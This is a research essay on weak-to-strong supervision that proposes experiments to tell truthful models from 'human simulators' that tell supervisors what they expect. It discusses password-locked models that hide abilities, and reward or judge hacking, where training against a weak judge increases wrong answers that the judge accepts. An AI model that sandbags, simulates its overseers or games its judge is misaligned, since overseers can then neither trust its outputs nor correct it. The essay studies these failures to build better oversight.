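AlphaZero is an easier test than a language model of whether weak labels will select the truth over alternatives such as a human simulator. Its training never rewarded it for predicting or pleasing people, so it is unlikely to contain a human simulator. It also doesn't allow for human weaknesses in its opponents. In one puzzle, AlphaZero played a move that forced a draw, and a grandmaster objected that other moves would have kept the draw safe while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong. A language model does learn about human weaknesses,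 which makes a human simulator a more serious alternative to the truth.

Neither of the AlphaZero studies trained a probe on weak players' judgments. Burns and colleagues did use weak labels in chess, but their students were language models whose training data included human games. A more direct experiment would be to freeze AlphaZero's network, have club players label which positions contain a dangerous attack on the king, and train a probe on their labels. A second probe, trained on a strong engine's labels, would provide a ceiling for comparison. King safety is a better concept to test than who is winning, because AlphaZero is already trained to estimate the result.

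Club players make predictable mistakes, such as overrating an attack because the attacker has sacrificed a lot of material. The experiment would show whether the probe learns those mistakes or finds AlphaZero's better judgment, in a system with no pretraining leakage. Finding the better judgment would support the second and third premises for chess, but it would provide little evidence about a model that can predict its supervisor.

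A similar experiment could train a linear probe on KataGo's activations, using people's correct labels for ring-shaped groups. If a probe trained on some shapes detected danger in others, the network would contain information that it fails to use in play. If the probe failed even on shapes like those in its training set, there would be nothing useful for a linear probe to extract, and people would have to teach KataGo the concept.

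## Which observations would tell the two readings apart?

Asking club players to label positions for AlphaZero would be a useful experiment because optimists and pessimists expect different results from it. They expect much the same thing from another high PGR on a familiar task. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a high PGR has a probability of 0.9 if the optimists are right and 0.8 if the pessimists are. Someone who starts at even odds and then sees a high PGR should give the optimistic reading a probability of

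$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

At that rate, it would take 19 independent results to get from 50% to 90%, and results from models trained on the same web pages aren't independent. A low PGR would be more informative, since it would lower the probability from 50% to 33%. If the two probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, a single positive result would raise it from 50% to 78%.

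So a good test is one where the two probabilities are far apart. These are some candidates:

| Test | Optimists expect | Pessimists expect | Main confound | Nearest results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels on a subject kept out of pretraining | PGR about as high as with ordinary pretraining | Much lower PGR, though the model has the knowledge | Later text that gets past the filter | Burns and colleagues tried this with image models; tests of date-limited language models used correct examples |
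| The same student before and after reinforcement learning adds a skill | Weak labels elicit the new skill as well as the old ones | The ceiling rises but the student barely improves | The training may only sharpen an old skill | Yue and colleagues compared models before and after, without weak labels |
| Accuracy as the number of weak labels grows | An early plateau near the ceiling | A slow climb, or a plateau far below the ceiling | A biased supervisor also causes a plateau | Theory and experiments on eliciting and teaching, mostly without a weak supervisor |
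| Cases where the truth and the supervisor's predicted answer differ | The student is mostly right | The student mostly gives the supervisor's answer | People may be easier to predict than small models | Burns and colleagues found some copying of model supervisors, and less in larger students |
| Weak players label positions for a superhuman game program | A probe finds the program's better judgment | A probe learns the players' mistakes | The program never learned to predict people | Probes on AlphaZero, with labels that a program computed |
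| Predictions that experiments, proofs or events settle later | The student is right even where people were wrong | The student repeats what people believed at the time | The claims that get settled may be the easy ones | Date-limited models' surprise at later events, without weak labels |

Testing the whole pessimistic reading takes more than one experiment. Researchers can test whether elicitation depends on leakage by keeping a subject out of pretraining, and they can use disputed cases to test whether weak labels select a human simulator. Alien concepts are the hardest to test because researchers need to have the concept themselves to score the answers.

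### Models that stop at 1930

Filtering one subject out of web text is difficult, because people mention most subjects in passing all over the web. Using only text from before a certain date is easier, since nobody could have written about a discovery before it happened.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The researchers also trained a second model, with the same design and computing budget, on modern web text. The project's page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers this second model for controlled comparisons.

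Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts to write a new one. These models did far worse than web-trained ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One of the models, talkie, saw a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that talkie understands inverse functions, but a one-character change is weak evidence for that.

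With many more examples, the missing knowledge matters less. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm reports fine-tuning the 1930 model and its modern twin on 100,000 recorded sessions of an AI agent working on software. The 1930 model then solved 4.48% of 446 real software problems and the modern twin solved 5.75%, a difference of about six problems. Both scores are very low and self-reported, but they suggest that enough examples can teach a skill that pretraining left out. A test of elicitation therefore has to keep the number of labels small.

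Neither experiment used weak labels. The cutoff dates are also less strict than they look. The 1930 model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model limited to text from before 1424, whose author later found eighteenth-century editorial additions in 19% of its documents. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a set of 2,344 historical events that tests both a model's knowledge and whether it keeps to its cutoff.

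A series of models with different training cutoffs would be even more useful. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one called ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained only on text available by that year. Researchers could give every version the same weak labels about a discovery from, say, 2012. If elicitation depends on leakage, the gain should first appear in the version whose training text includes the discovery. If earlier versions also show the gain, they must have inferred something that their training text did not contain.

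### A test with boiling points

Chemists have measured the boiling points of many compounds since 1930. A model that has read older chemistry might estimate some of them from patterns, for example that boiling points tend to rise as a chain of carbon atoms gets longer, so it could have the knowledge without having read the measurements.

The task would be to say which of two compounds has the higher boiling point. The researchers would fine-tune a small pre-1931 model on compounds measured before 1931, then have it label pairs of compounds that chemists first measured in 1931 or later. The 1930 model and its modern twin would both train on those labels. Both should be base models, because the developers used Claude to judge the 1930 model's answers when they turned it into a chat assistant.

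For a ceiling, the researchers would train each student on a small number of correct labels. They would also score it before any fine-tuning, since weak labels are useful only if they improve on what the student could already do. These invented results show what to look for:

| Student | Supervisor | Trained on weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern twin | 62% | 86% | 92% | 0.80 |
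| 1930 model, first possible result | 62% | 72% | 74% | 0.83 |
| 1930 model, second possible result | 62% | 64% | 74% | 0.17 |

A PGR of 0.83 would count against the pessimists, because weak labels would have worked about as well without leaked answers as with them. A PGR of 0.17 would count against the optimists, because the 74% ceiling suggests that the 1930 model had some relevant knowledge that the weak labels didn't elicit. With 2,000 test pairs, random error in the PGR would be roughly 0.1, so the two outcomes would be easy to tell apart. If the ceiling were no higher than the supervisor's score, the model probably wouldn't have learned enough chemistry for the test to distinguish the two readings.

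The researchers could look for leaks by comparing the model's accuracy on compounds first measured in the late 1920s with its accuracy on those first measured in the early 1930s. Chemistry didn't change at the end of 1930, so a sudden drop in accuracy would mean that the model had been remembering answers. Text from after the cutoff would hide that drop if it had leaked into the training data, so the researchers would also have to search the training text for the later compounds by name.

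The supervisor could also teach the student some chemistry, so it would help to follow Goel and colleagues and report separately how the student does on pairs that the supervisor got wrong.

Bad scans are another problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing budget, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Chemical formulae probably suffer more than ordinary prose, so garbled text might explain a poor result.

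### How many labels a pointer needs

If weak labels only point to a rule the student already has, a few hundred may be enough. Suppose the student has *K* candidate rules and a fraction *p* of the labels are correct. If the errors are random and each wrong rule matches half the labels, the number needed is at least about

$$n \approx \frac{\log_2 K}{1 - H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

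where *H(p)* measures how much of each label is noise. To pick one rule out of a million takes about 170 labels if 70% are correct, and about 690 if 60% are.

Teaching takes more examples than elicitation. In one of the simplified models Donoway and colleagues analyse, a task consists of many separate concepts, and the student has to see an example of each. If there are 1,000 concepts and examples arrive at random, the student needs about 7,500 examples on average to see every concept at least once, assuming the labels are correct.

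Experiments have found that elicitation can require very little information or very few trained parameters. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information in a single example can often elicit much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap it measured.

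There are also cases in between. In Awano and Suzuki's mathematical model, pretraining only narrows the search, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), where *s* is the number of dimensions left to search. Doubling *s* takes about 2.8 times as many examples.

An early plateau doesn't prove that the labels only elicited what the student already knew. Yao and colleagues show that a student can improve quickly and then stop at a level set by its supervisor's bias. A fast initial rise can also come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

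Researchers could calibrate the curve with students whose knowledge they control. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. A locked model has the ability by design, while the 1930 model's training data contains nothing about Python. If weak labels produced the same curve for both, its shape could not distinguish elicitation from teaching.

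Even a well-calibrated curve can't show whether the student is reporting the truth or simulating a human. A model that can already predict people needs only a few labels to learn that it should predict its supervisor, so its agreement with the supervisor would level off early too. The researchers would also need to plot how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes as the number of labels grows. If that rate keeps rising after accuracy has levelled off, the student is using the extra labels to learn about its supervisor.

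### Before and after reinforcement learning

Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 67%, and the ceiling is 70%. Reinforcement learning then adds a skill that raises the ceiling to 80%, but the student trained on weak labels reaches only 69%. PGR falls from 0.7 to 0.45. The weak labels bring out only 2 of the 10 new points, but would bring out about 7 if they worked as well on the new skill as on the old ones.

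A date-limited model called GPT-1900 could be the student in this test. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version trained with reinforcement learning to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect contradict nineteenth-century physics. That version scored 0.58 on its author's evaluation. Researchers could train the versions from before and after this training on the same weak labels about physics. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* reports that the standard GPT-1900's training data includes some text from after 1900, so the cleaner version it describes would be a better starting point.

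Researchers would first have to show that reinforcement learning had added a new skill and not just improved an existing one. Otherwise both sides would expect a high PGR.

### A test with predictable human mistakes

Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest models, which would replace the small model's errors with human ones. Adults would also work as supervisors on questions with tempting wrong answers.

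One group of people would label 2,000 training questions, and another would answer 1,000 test questions, so that the researchers knew where most people go wrong. The questions should be new, because models have probably read the correct answers to famous puzzles. Suppose the majority is wrong on 300 test questions. Overall accuracy could hide what a student has learned from the labels:

| Student | Right where people are right | Right where people are wrong | Overall |
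|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 of 700 | 50 of 300 | 75% |
| B | 560 of 700 | 190 of 300 | 75% |

Both students have the same PGR, but A's answers are mostly the ones people would give, while B's are usually right when people are wrong. The measure should therefore be accuracy on the 300 disputed questions, which would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

To test whether a better model of people makes things worse, the researchers could make two copies of the student. Before training on the labels, one copy would read thousands of the labellers' explanations of their answers to unrelated questions, and the other would read the same amount of text by other people. The researchers would check that the reading had worked by asking both copies to predict the labellers' answers. They would also check that both copies still represented the truth by training a probe on correct answers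 to other disputed questions.

Suppose the copy given the explanations scored 30% on the disputed questions and the other scored 60%. If the probe recovered the true answers equally well from both, this would count strongly against the optimists, because training on the labels would have led the first copy to give other answers even though it still represented the true ones. If both copies scored 60%, even though one had become much better at predicting the labellers, this would count against the pessimists. Either result would be more convincing if it held for larger students. Training another copy on the same labels, but with the errors moved to random questions, would show how much of any failure came from the errors being predictable.

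The most similar earlier tests, by Burns and colleagues and by Canavan and colleagues, included someone's opinion in the prompt, so the models didn't have to predict it.

### Checks that come later

If nobody knows the answer to a question today, people can't label it correctly, but they may be able to score guesses about it next year. Mathematicians could guess which of 1,000 open statements are true, researchers could train a model on some of those guesses, and formal proofs could settle the statements one by one. OpenAI's results from the autumn of 2026 suggest there would be plenty of proofs. Researchers could run the same experiment with predictions about new materials, which laboratories would test.

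However, the statements that get settled may be unusually easy. If proofs settle 200 of 1,000 predictions and the model was right on 170, it looks 85% accurate, but its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anything from 17% to 97%. The researchers should choose the statements and record the predictions in advance, and report how many are still unsettled.

Researchers can test a date-limited model on later events without waiting for them to happen. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured the surprisal of each one under the 1930 model. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows roughly how far ahead the model's knowledge reaches, but it doesn't test weak labels.

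Researchers could take a model whose training text ends in 1930, train it on weak labels for forecasts, choose the training method using only events up to 1935, and test the result on the 1950s. If the model were still more accurate than its supervisor, that would support the optimists' fourth premise, that a concept learned on cases people can judge extends to cases they can't. If its advantage disappeared after a few years, it might have learned what people in 1930 expected, or the 1950s might just have been hard to foresee from 1930. Comparing it with a copy trained on correct labels would help to separate these explanations. Any leaked knowledge of the United Nations would invalidate the questions related to it.

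### Questions that nobody will ever check

Some answers can't be checked later. If a model says that the diamond is safe in its vault, everyone who looks agrees, and nobody can ever find out whether that's true, the model could be either faithful or a human simulator.

A faithful model would sometimes contradict people, unlike a perfect simulator of those people. But a model that is wrong would also contradict them, as would a simulator of a more suspicious reviewer. People who can't check the vault can't tell a correct warning from a false alarm.

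Suppose a model is either faithful or a simulator that gives the same answers as a faithful one on everything anyone will ever check. Each of those answers is equally likely from either, so someone who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million checked answers.

Delayed checks reduce the number of such questions but can't eliminate them. They will catch a model that simulates today's reviewers when an experiment proves those reviewers wrong. They won't catch a model that simulates what people will believe after the experiment, because by then people will believe the truth. That model will still be wrong on questions that no experiment will test. Choosing at random which answers to check doesn't help with these questions, since the model may be able to tell that nobody can check them.

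### Changing what the model represents

Changing a model's activations could provide evidence that isn't available from its answers. If a probe finds a feature that seems to mean "the diamond is in the vault", researchers can change that feature and see what else changes. If the model uses the feature to keep track of the diamond, its prediction for a weight sensor under the pedestal should change too. Changing a feature that means "the guard thinks the diamond is there" should affect the model's prediction of what the guard will say, but not its prediction for the sensor.

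The researchers could then change one feature while holding the other fixed, and see which one the model's answer depends on. They wouldn't need to know where the diamond was, so they could do this even in cases nobody can check. If the answer changed with the guard's belief but not with the diamond's location, that would be good evidence of a human simulator.

A failed intervention would be weaker evidence than a successful one. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide abilities behind a password, then tried several ways to bring them out. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best and activation steering, which changes the activations directly, wasn't effective. Steering can therefore fail even when the ability is present. Changing activations directly can also put the network into a state that no real input produces,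 which makes its response hard to interpret.

Researchers also have to know what should follow from a feature before they can test it. They know that a missing diamond changes the reading on a weight sensor, but they may not know what an alien concept should change. A successful intervention would show that the answer depends on the model's representation of the diamond, but that representation could still be wrong, just as KataGo wrongly rates some rings of stones as safe. And if the model has never computed the answer, there is no feature for researchers to change.

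## How should supervision differ under each reading?

Developers are training models before anyone has run most of the tests that could separate the two readings, and they already leave much of the rating to other models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite technical reports from Moonshot AI and the Qwen team on using human experts, language models or both to rate work that no program can check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect that developers may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next. The older model would then literally be a weak supervisor.

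### If a few good labels are enough

If labels only have to point to knowledge the model already has, the supervisor mainly has to choose between many cheap labels and fewer careful ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways of splitting a budget between the two. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and the price of a weak label, from a model with half a billion parameters, at 10 cents. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the weak labels first and the correct ones second. These are averages over three sets of common-sense questions:

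| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With a budget of $257, the best split for ordinary training is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones. The two examples in the prompt had weak labels, and correcting those labels made little difference. Mallen and Belrose think the examples help by making the task more salient.

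Larger models needed fewer careful labels. On exam questions, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably elicit the 8B model's knowledge, but 256 elicited most of the 70B version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. The service or the model's earlier training may explain part of that result. If the trend continues, an optimist should pay for dozens of careful labels instead of thousands of hurried ones.

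But the careful labels in this experiment are the correct answers, and supervisors can't buy correct answers for a million-line program at any price. They would have to spend the money on labeling programs short enough to check and hope that the concept extends to longer ones, as the optimists' fourth premise assumes.

Consistency checks take less work because they need no correct labels. Burns and colleagues suggest cross-examining the student and looking for answers that contradict one another. This would catch a student that calls a program safe under one wording and unsafe under another, but it would miss a human simulator whose answers are consistent.

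### If a rival is more salient

When training tends to pick out something other than the truth, which cases people label matters more than how many. The hurried reviewers' 1,000 labels matched "looks right" 800 times and the truth 700 times. A careful label on a program whose appearance is misleading matches the truth but not "looks right", so just over 100 of these labels would put the truth ahead. If the programs were chosen at random, it would take about 500 careful labels, because only one program in five has a misleading appearance.

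Supervisors can look for such programs only if they suspect what the rival is. Mallen and Belrose tried an automatic method that buys correct labels for the examples where the student is closest to 50/50 after training on weak labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget, which is within the margin of error, and made no difference at the other budgets in the table. A student that has already adopted the rival will be confident about the misleading programs, so the method would skip them. Supervisors would do better to have people deliberately write programs that look right but fail.

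Shi and colleagues warn that simple filtering of doubtful labels can lower the quality of the questions left for training and weaken the student on hard ones. Those hard questions may be the ones that distinguish the truth from its alternatives.

Testing the student on a second dataset can expose a rival that works only on the first. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others meant to capture the same quality. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another.

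Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels moves the model towards features specific to one dataset. They therefore added a training penalty when the student's activations drifted from those of the pretrained model. This method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even so, one student beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on its own helpfulness data but scored 2.61 points below it on another dataset, so testing only on the first would have made the training look successful.

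### Debate as help for the supervisor

A supervisor who can't find a mistake may still recognise it when someone points it out. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides between them. Debate suits knowledge that the model can express in human terms, so it is more promising if the problem is low salience than if it is alien concepts.

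Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined debate with weak supervision. (This is a different Lang from the one who studied expansion.) Their method has three steps:

1. Two copies of Qwen-14B debate each question for three turns.
2. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B learn the task from correct labels, each with a different debate added to every question.
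3. The student, another Qwen-14B, trains on the average of their predictions.

Compared with ordinary weak supervision, PGR rose from 0.44 to 0.76 on science questions, from 0.51 to 0.69 on reading comprehension and from 0.30 to 0.57 on common sense. Those gains amount to about one percentage point of accuracy or less, because the supervisor and the ceiling were never more than four points apart. PGR also doubled on preferences between chat replies, from 0.35 to 0.70, but that figure is meaningless because the ceiling there was 50.8% and guessing would score about 50%.

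Four supervisors that shared one debate per question reached a PGR of only 0.53 on the science questions, compared with 0.50 for a single supervisor. Most of the gain came from giving each supervisor its own debate. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already used debate in a similar way, with the weak model reading the final arguments before labelling each answer.

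Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge decide whether an answer is right, using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic in those pairs was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked less on its own once it had a critique to read. One judge's rate of independent checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, so a supervisor can skip the rest of the debate. The experiment didn't train any model on the resulting labels.

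Results with human judges are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that comparison has a p-value of 1.0, so the data provide no evidence that the benefit carries over. In an earlier experiment summarised by MATS, a research training programme, debate raised people's accuracy from 60% to 88% and that of weaker models from 48% to 76%. The debaters in that experiment could quote a text that the judges couldn't see. Elasky and colleagues note that debate has a smaller advantage when judges can read the text themselves.

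### If people lack the concept or the model hasn't done the work

Neither careful labels nor debate will help much if nobody can recognise the concept. The first priority should then be teaching people to recognise it, as with the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. In the meantime, supervisors can label outcomes such as crashes.

Another option is bootstrapping, which approaches a very strong model in stages. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate sizes between their weakest chess model and the final student, and had each model label puzzles for the next larger one. Accuracy then kept rising as students grew, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision. But bootstrapping helped only slightly on the NLP tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Chess was the only one of the three where PGR had clearly fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so smaller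 steps could help more there.

An intermediate model's concepts might be closer to human ones than the final model's are. That would make bootstrapping useful against alien concepts, but the chess experiment doesn't test this. When people write the first labels, bootstrapping also risks reinforcing their mistakes. If the first student learns the predictable ones, it may pass them on more consistently than the people did, which would make them easier for the next student to copy.

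If the model hasn't worked out the answer yet, supervisors have to influence its reasoning. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model then revises it. The critic only has to suggest a useful change, not solve the problem or grade the answer. This improved strong models on tests of reasoning and alignment, but the gains depended on good critiques, so the method filters out poor ones before training.

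When weak rewards fail to improve a model's reasoning, Rahman and colleagues recommend spending computing time on earlier training with worked reasoning rather than on training for longer with those rewards. This advice applies when the reward has levelled off and test performance is flat.

### When a model trains against the judge

Burns and colleagues hope to use weak supervision to build superhuman reward models and safety classifiers, then use those to align other models. Their experiments measured only the reward models' accuracy. They list the effect of training another model against a reward model as an open question.

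Suppose a model gets 5 of every 100 hard questions right. A judge accepts 4 of the 5 right answers and about 5 of the 95 wrong ones, so about 94% of its verdicts are correct. But more than half of the answers it rewards are wrong. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that get rewarded more common, so the model will soon produce many more of the wrong answers the judge accepts.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this by training two small Qwen models on school maths problems against language-model judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. None of the 12 model-judge pairings raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points. The table gives results for the smaller model with four of the judges, along with each judge's AUROC before training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of right answers.

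| Judge | AUROC | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Model's accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45%, 91% | 33%, 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43%, 99% | 33%, 2% |

In one wrong solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. More accurate judges generally accepted fewer wrong answers late in training. But accuracy fell much further with the OLMo judge than with the Llama judge, even though their AUROCs were almost the same, so a judge's test score doesn't reliably predict how far accuracy will fall.

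The same training with correct answers as the reward raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy by 5.4 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one, so the judge may not be the reason accuracy stayed at 33% in the first row.

Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem with much stronger models. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions for the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so adding self-criticism recovered about 45% of the gap between judge-based training and the checker (a different gap from the one in PGR). Holding accuracy steady is more useful than the two extra points, because a supervisor without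 correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limiting them to 150 words fixed this but also removed some useful explanation.

None of these judges learned from weak labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to testing an elicited judge. It compares two reward models that score individual reasoning steps, one trained with labels and one without. A model trained against the labeled version collapsed after about 30 rounds and began giving empty answers, while a model trained against the unlabeled version took substantially longer to start exploiting it. The paper doesn't establish whether this difference came from training without labels or from the training method.

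Choosing the judge with the best test score can also backfire. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judges that reason before scoring beat simpler judges on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a model trains against them. *CriticHack* (2026) found that training robots against a visual reward model with good overall accuracy could raise both their success rate and the number of times they handled the wrong object, which anyone tracking only successes would have missed.

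### Choosing before the answer is known

Some precautions make sense on either reading. Supervisors can carefully label some disputed cases, keep those labels out of training, and use them throughout training to retest the judge on the model's latest answers. Optimists need careful labels anyway, and pessimists can use them to detect when the student has learned a rival to the intended concept. Supervisors can also add one independent critique, after using questions with known answers to check that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge still does its own checking.

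If supervisors act on the optimistic reading and it is wrong, the student will do well on everything they can check, so they may not notice the error. Training other models against that student would spread its mistakes. Acting on the pessimistic reading when it is wrong mostly wastes time and money. For example, Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added a critic, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. But too much caution can also do harm if it leads supervisors to collect many more labels with the same predictable mistakes.

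Pessimists can also choose the wrong remedy. If a concept is alien to humans, making the nearest human concept more salient will strengthen a competing concept. If the model only needs more reasoning to reach the answer, people could spend months looking for an alien concept that isn't there. It makes sense to let the model reason at length first, since that is easiest, then label disputed cases, and only then teach people new concepts.
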